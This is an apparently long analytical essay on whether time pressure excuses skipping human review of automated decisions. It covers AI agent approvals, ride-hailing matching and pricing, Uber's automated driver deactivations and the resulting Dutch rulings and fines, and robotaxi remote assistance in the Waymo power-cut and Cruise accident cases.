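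The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Some people who accepted wrong answers in these studies said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Samples of 12 give only rough estimates, but the results suggest that speeding up review may help people meet a deadline without helping them catch more errors.

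### Longer deadlines and fewer cases

Premise 1 is false when the operator chose the deadline and can wait for a reviewer, as Hertz could with its damage charges. It is also false for most coding agents, since a command to delete a file is usually as useful ten minutes later. Reviewing a coding agent's actions takes the user's attention and leaves less work finished, so the case for skipping review depends on premise 3. As a rough indication of how much work is lost, Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users who let the automated check replace their approvals completed about 25 percent more code changes. However, these users chose the setting themselves and may have been more productive anyway.

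A second objection is that people need not review everything. Suppose the software making 3,000 decisions a minute sets aside nine in every 10,000 for a person. That leaves 2.7 cases a minute, which one reviewer can handle. Selection reduces the number of reviewers needed from 1,000 to one, but each selected case now takes 3.3 minutes on average, including time in the queue, so this works only if the software can hold those cases that long.

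It also has to pick the right cases. Kasneci and Kasneci would sort by risk: software carries out low-risk actions alone, a person confirms medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones need independent verification. Other researchers have trained software to recognise the cases that it should hand to a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, select parts of a case instead. They divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had a language model score them all. In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about one aspect as well is proportional to

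*b*² × *v*

where *v* is how much human scores vary in ways that the model's scores do not predict, and *b* is how strongly this unpredicted part affects the final rating. A model that scores every paper too generously by the same amount needs no human help, because a formula can subtract the excess. A model that gives nearly every paper the same score does need help, provided the aspect matters to the rating.

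Tan and colleagues tested the method on up to 3,408 conference submissions. Human scores on three of the ten aspects, combined with the model's scores, predicted the final rating almost as well as human scores on all ten. Choosing the aspects that mattered most, or those on which person and model disagreed most, worked substantially worse. The test used past decisions. A language model had extracted the "human" scores from written reviews, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the predictions look too accurate. Peer reviewers also have weeks to assess a submission, but the principle still applies to faster systems because it directs human attention to where a person's judgement is likely to change the outcome.

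Any method of selecting actions for human review can fail to flag a wrong one. This is most likely when the software that selects actions, the checker, resembles the software that takes them. Ghanem proposes measuring the resemblance by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the acting software's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from other sources. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently. Suppose the acting software takes 3,000 actions a minute, 30 of them wrong, and the checker misses a tenth of errors from other sources. If the two fail independently, the checker misses three wrong actions a minute. If both are built on the same underlying model and the checker misses half of the acting software's errors, the ratio is 5 and it misses 15 a minute.

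Ghanem points out that reviewers can also lose their independence if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own view. An organisation that selects a few cases for review can hide the verdict until the reviewer has reached her own, but this would be unworkable at 3,000 cases a minute.

### Decisions that call for a person

Premise 3 treats human judgement as a way of preventing errors. Some decisions may also call for it because the person affected has a claim to have somebody consider her case and answer for the result. If software chose which workers to dismiss and made fewer mistakes than managers, the inequality would favour the software, but a dismissed worker could reasonably object that nobody had considered her case.

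This objection succeeds against premise 3, since comparing costs cannot settle what someone is owed, but people still lack the time to review every action. Sometimes an operator can split the decision, so that software takes a temporary step immediately and a person takes the lasting one later. For example, a bank's software can hold a suspicious payment within a second, and an employee can later decide whether to close the account.

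Military force is harder to divide in this way. According to the Financial Times column, software can shorten the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, which casts doubt on how much control people really have. If a strike requires human judgement and there is no time for it, premises 1 and 2 become reasons not to strike. Giving an officer three seconds to approve the strike would not meet the requirement, because that is too little time to judge it.

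### Whether people supervise any better

Under this argument, people would set limits, watch the system and correct it instead of approving each action. Ghanem would leave them three functions: deciding what the system is supposed to do, answering for it, and halting it as a last resort. But people who cannot review individual actions may also do this work poorly.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing automated systems erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared she is when it fails. Citing Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, they also object that the rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people realistically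 can. An organisation can then comply by appointing an overseer without finding out whether she catches anything.

Evidence from coding agents is mixed. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent, but the reasons for the interruptions make that less certain. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous action.

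People seem to engage more when they judge something larger than a single step. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, and no experiment like the one with planted commands shows how many dangerous plans people catch. Still, a plan comes up less often and gives the user context that an isolated command lacks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes people who already work this way. They set constraints beforehand or check the result afterwards, and they adjust their effort to the risk and the time available.

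Asking people to decide in advance helps only if they do so. In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants wrote standing rules before the simulated day began. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the moment of action. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40 percent of all overreach, compared with about 60 percent among people who reviewed every action. Yan recruited some participants separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Still, it suggests that an operator cannot count on standing rules to reduce reviewers' work unless the rules settle most cases without asking.

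The best reply to Green and to Mitchell and colleagues is therefore limited. Work done before or after the action is not bound by the action's deadline, so an organisation can give it more time, rotate tired staff and measure what they catch. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, to keep up the skills they will need when the automation fails. None of this is possible within a five-second approval. But supervisors who must stop a system while it is working still face a deadline, and if nobody can show that they act in time, the operator has no more reason to rely on them than on reviewers.

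A person who cannot review every action may still be blamed for failures. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her 2019 paper, which the Financial Times column quotes, she wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails, whether or not anyone intended this.

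An organisation can create such a position without noticing. Ten reviewers who need 20 seconds a case can read 30 of the 3,000 decisions made each minute, or 1 percent. If their employer requires a reviewer's approval for all 3,000, they will approve 99 percent without reading them, and eventually one of them will be on record as having approved a serious mistake. The employer could have calculated this beforehand, so whoever set the workload should bear most of the responsibility.

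## Ride-hailing apps: matching, pricing and account suspension

A ride-hailing company's software assigns rides to drivers, sets fares and sometimes blocks a driver's account. Riders will wait only seconds or minutes for a driver, and even less for a fare. The decision to block an account can usually wait much longer, but Uber automated some of those decisions too, and a wrongly blocked driver can lose all her income from the app.

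### How batch matching works

The simplest way to assign rides is to send each rider the nearest free driver as soon as the request comes in. Azagirre and colleagues show with two riders and two drivers why this can work badly. Rider 1 requests a ride at 6:00 pm and Rider 2 at 6:01. The pickup times are:

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Rider 1 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Rider 2 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

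If Rider 1 gets the nearest driver, B, then driver A has to pick up Rider 2, and the two pickup times total 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 reduces the total to 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

Lyft's software looks for the better assignment by treating all the requests and free drivers it collects every few seconds as one batch. It gives each possible pair of a rider *i* and a driver *j* a weight, *w*(*i*, *j*), which measures how good that match would be. It then chooses the matches that

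maximise the sum of *w*(*i*, *j*) × *a*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the software makes the match and 0 if it does not. Each rider can have at most one driver, and each driver at most one rider.

Suppose the weight is 15 minus the pickup time in minutes. Sending B to Rider 1 and A to Rider 2 scores 13 + 5 = 18. Swapping the drivers scores 12 + 10 = 22, so the software chooses that assignment. Ten riders and ten drivers can pair up in about 3.6 million ways, but mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to find the best assignment without trying them all. Lyft also filters out some pairs beforehand to keep the problem small.

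A person who reviewed only Rider 1's match would probably reject it, because a closer driver was free. To see that the match was right, she would have to look at the other matches in the batch and redo much of the software's calculation. More time alone would therefore not make her review useful.

Under the better assignment, Rider 1 waits four minutes, one for Rider 2's request to arrive and three for Driver A, when he could have had Driver B in two. Rider 2 waits five minutes instead of ten. By adding up everyone's minutes, the company makes Rider 1 wait longer so that Rider 2 can wait much less. That is a reasonable policy, but Lyft's staff made this choice between riders when they chose the weights.

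In practice a batch lasts only a few seconds, so the software would often match Rider 1 before Rider 2 appeared. It can delay Rider 1's request, but this helps only if another request is likely. It can also swap drivers after making a match, so an assignment made at 6:00 can still change at 6:01.

### Weights that change while the system runs

Matching drivers with riders by pickup time ignores where the ride ends. A driver who takes someone to a busy district will soon find another passenger, while one who ends up in a quiet suburb may not. In 2021 Lyft began to account for this with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its choices according to the results of earlier ones.

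The software estimates how much a free driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of being free in Oakland at 7 am is $225. The weight of a match is then the amount by which the trip improves the driver's prospects:

weight = *r* + (1 − *p*) × (*γ*^*d* × *V*(destination) − *V*(now))

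Here *r* is the expected fare, *p* the probability that somebody cancels, *V* the value of a place and time, and *d* the length of the trip. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later earnings count for less.

Suppose a driver's current position is worth $100 and she could take either of two riders, each paying $20. One is going downtown, where her position would be worth $110, and the other is going to a suburb, where it would be worth $85. If we ignore cancellations and discounting, the downtown trip has a weight of 20 + 110 − 100 = $30 and the suburban trip has a weight of 20 + 85 − 100 = $5.

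After each match, the software moves its estimate of the starting position's value part of the way towards what the trip turned out to be worth. If it moves a tenth of the way, the downtown trip raises the estimate from $100 to $103. A driver who stays idle lowers it slightly. The next batch uses the new values. In Miami, the values adjusted to demand over New Year without anyone at Lyft having to change a setting. Azagirre and colleagues found that they rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to about the previous week's levels towards the end of the week.

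Learning of this kind limits what staff can approve beforehand. They can test the method of learning but not the exact rule that will run, because the learned values will depend on what riders and drivers do later. Lyft responded by keeping these values fairly simple, as weighted sums of factors such as zone, time and type of vehicle. Deep neural networks can capture more detail, but Azagirre and colleagues considered them too opaque to run such a critical part of the business in real time. Even with this simpler approach, an early version overlooked some features of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

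*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system that the Chinese company DiDi has used. The system matches riders and drivers every two seconds and updates its values every ten. To weight each possible match, it combines the fare, the change in the driver's prospects and a penalty for drawbacks such as a distant pickup, then multiplies the result by the probability that the ride will take place.

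DiDi's engineers used a search program to set the relative importance of these parts. They chose an objective, such as total driver income, and the program tried different settings in a simulation. For one large city, it gave the immediate fare a weight of 0.43 at the start of the day and 0.008 at the end, when the software had learned more about where drivers would do well. An employee who wanted to know why a driver had received a particular ride would have to trace the decision through several layers of calculation that no person had chosen directly.

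DiDi's software also updates its values before a ride's outcome is known, because collecting every outcome immediately was impractical. It uses a predicted probability of completion instead. If that prediction is wrong for some neighbourhood, the error affects both the matches there and the updates based on them. Staff can find such an error by comparing predictions with completed rides, but probably not by looking at one match.

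### How Lyft and DiDi tested their systems

A company cannot reliably test new matching software by using it for only half of its riders, because both halves share the same drivers. If the new software moves drivers to better places, the other riders benefit too, and the comparison is misleading.

Lyft therefore switched whole regions between the old and new software. It randomly chose which to use in each block of hours and reversed the choice a week later, so that it could compare the same hours in both weeks, such as two Monday mornings. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch. The blocks had to be longer than four hours, and Lyft discarded the data from around each switch.

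With the new software, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent. Rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1 percent. Lyft estimated that the change would add more than $30 million in revenue a year.

Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lyft, conclude that drivers also benefited, but their main results include no figure for drivers' hourly pay. Drivers as a group can earn more when they complete more rides, though each driver's hourly pay also depends on fares and on how many others are working.

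DiDi did measure driver income. For two weeks in five cities, it switched between the new software and its standard method every three hours. The table shows the change under the new software.

| City | Total driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| I (large) | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II (large) | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV (medium) | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V (small) | −0.74% | −0.82% |
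| VI (small) | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average, weighted by number of requests | +1.34% | +0.42% |

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that the simple method already works well in small cities, where riders and drivers are few and far apart. They give no margins of error for these figures, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

DiDi's three-hour test blocks were also barely longer than the time Lyft's measures took to settle, so the test may have missed part of the effect. After DiDi introduced the software across a major city in December 2021, the researchers compared that city with 36 others nearby and estimated an improvement of about 5.3 percent in a measure whose exact contents they did not disclose. They cautioned that the system had not run long enough for a firm conclusion.

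With two weeks of data, managers can detect a 1 percent fall in completed rides in a small city. They can then keep the old software there and use the new version elsewhere.

Besides setting the objective, staff decide which driver-rider pairs the software may consider and how heavily to penalise a long pickup. When making these choices, they need to consider how the gains are divided among drivers. Software that maximises total earnings treats an assignment that earns two drivers $30 each as equal to one that earns them $50 and $10. If a minor factor regularly favours the same driver, the other can lose income for months while the company's averages look excellent. Somebody has to compare earnings driver by driver to notice this.

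Both papers describe systems introduced in 2021, and the companies may have changed them since.

### Live pricing

When drivers become scarce, the nearest free one is further away, and the longer pickups make drivers scarcer still. Suppose 100 drivers each carry one rider at a time and an average ride lasts 15 minutes. With three-minute pickups, each ride occupies a driver for 18 minutes, and the drivers can serve about 333 riders an hour. With ten-minute pickups, they can serve only 240. If 300 people an hour request rides, the drivers can keep up when pickups take three minutes, but the queue keeps growing when they take ten.

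Economists call this a "wild goose chase". A temporary fare increase can stop it by discouraging some requests, so that the remaining riders get a driver nearby. According to Azagirre and colleagues, the company gains a more reliable service, but some riders can no longer afford it and may not come back.

Riders want to see a fare as soon as they open the app. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues note that riders may cancel before they receive a price, so no employee could approve each quote. The general level of fares in a district can change more slowly, so software could quote every rider immediately at the current level while an employee considered whether to double it. If the company had 50 districts and reconsidered each one every ten minutes, employees would make 300 decisions an hour. They would make far fewer if they reviewed only unusually large increases, though riders would wait longer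 for cars while an increase was under review.

Fares also affect matching. Lyft's software uses the fare to calculate a trip's weight and to update the values of places, so a pricing error could send drivers to the wrong part of the city even after someone has corrected the price. DiDi's software uses a rolling average of fares in each area to reduce the effect of brief promotions and price changes. Averaging of this kind is a useful precaution whenever one automatic system learns from another's output.

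For drivers, a price can change too quickly to be useful. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, told Swissinfo's *Uber-Fahrer* that the app drew drivers to areas with higher fares that had disappeared by the time they arrived. He has campaigned against the company, and his account does not show how often this happened. A driver who needs 15 minutes to reach an area cannot benefit from a price that lasts ten minutes, and if many drivers set out at once, their arrival ends the shortage. Guaranteeing the higher rate to drivers who set out promptly would help them, while human review of the price would do little.

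Some drivers object to automatic pay and ride allocation altogether. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim in the Netherlands alleges that both practices breach Article 22 of the GDPR because Uber's software determines, without human involvement, which rides and income drivers can get. One lost ride hardly matters, but thousands of allocations together determine a driver's income. If Uber relied on Article 22's exception for contracts, a person would have to be able to reconsider a driver's treatment afterwards. A person could review a month of allocations this way, but not each match as it happens.

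### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases about what ride-hailing companies must tell drivers. It largely granted the drivers' requests, according to the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, Uber told drivers it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. The drivers lost significant income and asked Uber for information about their personal data. Uber replied that people had been involved in the decisions. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court rejected this defence and found that the human reviews were "only a symbolic act". It also held that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

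Uber lost because it could not show that its reviewers had the information and authority to reach a different result. A longer deadline would not have fixed this, since an employee who examines a suspicious pattern of trips already has time to read the records and ask the driver for her side.

The drivers in the other two cases wanted to know more about routine decisions. WageIndicator reports that British drivers asked for information about Uber's batch matching, its advance pricing of rides and its calculation of average ratings. For the case against Uber's competitor Ola, it lists a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. A driver who sees only her own offers cannot tell whether the software treats her worse than others, so she needs this information before she can usefully ask a person to correct anything.

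In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April order. The penalty was €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case. The penalty concerned two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, and the court added €4,000 for each further day of delay. At that rate, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days.

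### The Dutch fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. According to the AP, the software permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low.

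The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million for other breaches. Uber is contesting both fines.

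The AP's reasoning resembles that of the 2023 judgment, but its finding about Uber's process is more severe. The court had found largely symbolic reviews, while the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Since a blocked driver cannot earn money through the app, the decisions affected drivers significantly and fell under the prohibition in Article 22. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to the authority.

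Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said of the deactivations, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) also reports that the AP's March 2025 draft guidance required reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted.

Uber disputes part of this account. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company denied ever automating permanent deactivation. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies included human review and a chance for drivers to dispute suspensions. The courts may have to settle the disagreement over permanent deactivations. Uber's defence of the temporary suspensions mainly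 concerns how long they lasted and what happened afterwards, so it remains unclear whether anyone reviewed the case before the driver lost access.

Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. That may help its argument about the fine, but it weakens any argument that human review was impractical, because it amounts to about one case every three days. The figure leaves out suspected fraud and covers only one of the years in question. The AP has not published its own count, according to PPC Land.

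The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 percent. Uber has appealed. No court had issued a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary of 4 November, mentions no step after the appeal.

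Mills & Reeve explain that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies rely on their "legitimate interests" to make some automated decisions that EU law would prohibit. Companies must still tell people about these decisions and let them contest the outcome and obtain human review, so it is uncertain whether Uber's process would have been lawful in Britain.

### What time pressure can excuse

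The deadlines below are rough estimates. Blocks for suspected fraud and deactivations for low ratings have separate rows because they differ in urgency.

| Action | Time available | Harm from one mistake | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a ride | Seconds to a few minutes | A longer wait or a less profitable ride | The match, until pickup, but not the lost time |
| Setting a fare | Seconds for a quote, minutes or more for the price level | A wrong payment or a trip not taken | The payment, by a refund |
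| Blocking an account for suspected fraud | Usually hours or days | All income from the app while the block lasts | The block, and the lost income if the company pays it back |
| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | Days or weeks | Possibly the driver's livelihood | The deactivation, but perhaps not the debts or missed rent that followed |

Time pressure is a good reason not to review individual matches or price quotes. Matches have a short deadline, a mistake usually does little harm, and a reviewer would learn little from a single match. The company is still responsible for examining patterns in both matches and quotes over weeks, especially differences in pay between drivers.

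Suspected fraud is harder, since a dishonest driver may continue while an employee reads the file. Sterling reported that Uber's software looked for unnecessary detours and for drivers who accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Suppose a driver suspected of detours would overcharge riders by $75 in a day if guilty, and would lose $150 of honest income in a day if innocent. Blocking her for a day pending review prevents more loss than it causes only if

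*q* × 75 > (1 − *q*) × 150

where *q* is the probability that she is guilty. This requires *q* to be above two-thirds.

Many fraud alarms would fall short of that. If 100 of 10,000 drivers cheat, software that catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest drivers would flag 90 cheats and 198 honest drivers. Only 31 percent of those flagged would be guilty. Uber could let flagged drivers keep driving for a day and refund any overcharged riders later. It could also withhold the disputed part of a fare, which would stop a driver from profiting from a detour without taking away her other income.

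When a company receives a credible report that a driver has attacked a passenger, it has good reason to block the account immediately, even though the driver may be innocent, because a refund cannot undo another attack. It can still have an employee examine the case within hours and pay the driver for the lost time if the report proves false. The need to act quickly does not justify leaving the account blocked until the driver manages to reach someone.

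A ride-hailing company almost always has time for an employee to review a case before it permanently deactivates a driver for low ratings. Ratings build up over many rides, so the company can start the review before the driver reaches the threshold. If a low rating did suggest an immediate danger, the company could block the driver temporarily while an employee read the complaints and heard from the driver.

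## Robotaxis and remote assistance

Software both drives a robotaxi and matches it with riders. It steers and brakes too quickly for a person to approve each movement, but robotaxi companies still employ people to respond remotely to requests from the cars. The companies call this work remote assistance.

### What the car asks

Remote assistance suits only questions that can wait. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck may send remote staff a request for help with something like an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

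Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, described a similar system in its reply to Markey. Its assistants' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each request goes to an available assistant with the right certification, who usually spends only seconds on it before taking one from another car. Assistants don't watch particular cars. The car stays in control of its driving while it waits, and it resolves most requests itself before an assistant responds.

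A remote assistant advises the car and the software decides whether to act on the advice, which reverses the usual roles of person and machine. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

The car could detect the cyclist itself, but when it requests help because it cannot interpret a scene, it has less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

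### Remote driving and network delay

In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, accelerates and brakes. If the network takes 150 milliseconds to carry the video to that person and another 150 to carry each command back, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about four metres during the delay, not counting the person's reaction time. At 10 miles an hour, it travels about 1.3 metres.

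Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position. Its staff can take over when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the software limits them to 10 miles an hour. The table shows what the seven companies told Markey's office.

| Company | One-way network delay, in milliseconds | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
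| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Aurora | Not given | No |

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used its creeping function outside training.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established such a threshold for remote assistance. Delay matters less in remote assistance. Waymo's cars wait "a matter of seconds" on average for an answer, and the network accounts for about 0.3 seconds of that with American staff and 0.5 seconds with staff abroad. The assistant may be looking at an outdated view of the scene, so the car has to check the path again before it moves.

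### How many assistants are on duty

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The number of cars driving per assistant was lower, because some cars are always parked or charging. Waymo treats its official ratio as confidential, and the other six companies gave no comparable figures in their replies.

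The ratio does not show how much the cars depend on people. Waymo's cars were making over 400,000 trips a week, about 34 for every hour an assistant was on duty. If each request took 20 seconds, an assistant working without pause could handle 180 requests an hour, or about five per trip. The same staff could serve cars that need help several times a trip or almost never. None of the seven companies disclosed how often staff intervene, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reported.

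About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Markey and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, have raised concerns about this. The Philippine staff hold local driving licences, and Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where its cars drive. Their knowledge of those rules probably matters more than the extra network delay, since answering a question about a school bus depends partly on knowing American traffic law. Markey's office did not establish where the assistant in the school bus case worked.

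Working conditions also differ. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

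Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and their requests came in a spike. Assistants fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many cars stopped or how long the delays lasted.

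A large team that shares one queue normally needs little spare capacity, as long as the cars ask for help at unrelated times. Suppose 70 assistants each take 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, almost every car gets an assistant immediately. If a power cut raises the rate to 240, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits almost a minute and a half for an assistant. Waymo could probably handle fewer questions of this kind than its total staff would allow, because only assistants with the right certification could answer them.

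Answering each car separately can also be the wrong approach in a traffic jam. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move one car before the next can go, and they can work out the order only by looking at the cars together.

As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet's software so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans, coordinate more closely with the city and update its training for emergency crews.

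The software change suits this problem because most of the cars were sending much the same request. Once someone establishes that a district has lost power, every car there can use that information. But the change removes some of a check that Waymo had added for safety, and a flood or an earthquake could still cause many cars to send requests about something else at once. Zoox takes a more general precaution by monitoring how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calling in more staff or reducing the number of robotaxis available. Having fewer robotaxis available limits new requests, but it cannot immediately help cars already stuck at a junction.

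### The Cruise accident of October 2023

Waiting for a remote assistant caused trouble in the power cut, but in an earlier accident a car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, caused harm because it did not wait for one.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the accident for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in that report and its technical appendix.

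| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It started moving again to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected while the car was pulling over |
| 5.8 | The car detected that a wheel was slipping and began to slow down |
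| 8.8 | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had failed to detect where she was and had misjudged both the car's position and which part of the car had hit her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car therefore pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. If its wheel had not slipped, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

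Pulling over is a standard way for a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after many minor collisions, but here it made the injuries worse.

If the remote staff connected five seconds after the impact, they had less than four seconds to understand a slightly delayed video and stop the car. Even a driver already at the controls can struggle to take over that fast. One assistant recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV", and another saw the car already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant.

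A Cruise manager planned to explain at a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that remote staff had classified the crash as minor, so the car was allowed to pull over. That classification cannot explain why the car began to pull over, because the car was already moving when the remote staff connected.

The car did not need to move a twentieth of a second after stopping. If it had stayed still, the remote staff would have had minutes to look. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have pushed the company's designers to make them move quickly. Waiting is also risky on a fast road, where another vehicle could hit the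 stationary car. A designer could reasonably have the car stay still after hitting something on a city street, but leave the lane on a freeway if remote staff do not answer its question.

Waymo told Markey that its cars pull over after they detect a collision, with or without a person's confirmation. An alert reaches staff in about 100 milliseconds, but they still need time to understand what happened. Whether this design avoids Cruise's mistake depends on how reliably the car detects a person underneath it, which Waymo did not discuss in its letter.

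Cruise also made poor use of what its remote staff knew. Koopman found no sign that anyone at the company had called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash, and the crews who arrived had to ask the remote staff, through the car, to keep it still. Cruise classified the accident as minor for about two hours. Most of its employees learned of the dragging only after an engineer examined data from the remote assistance centre and posted a message at 3:45 am. The company then did not point out the dragging in its first meetings with regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October.

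### What regulators require

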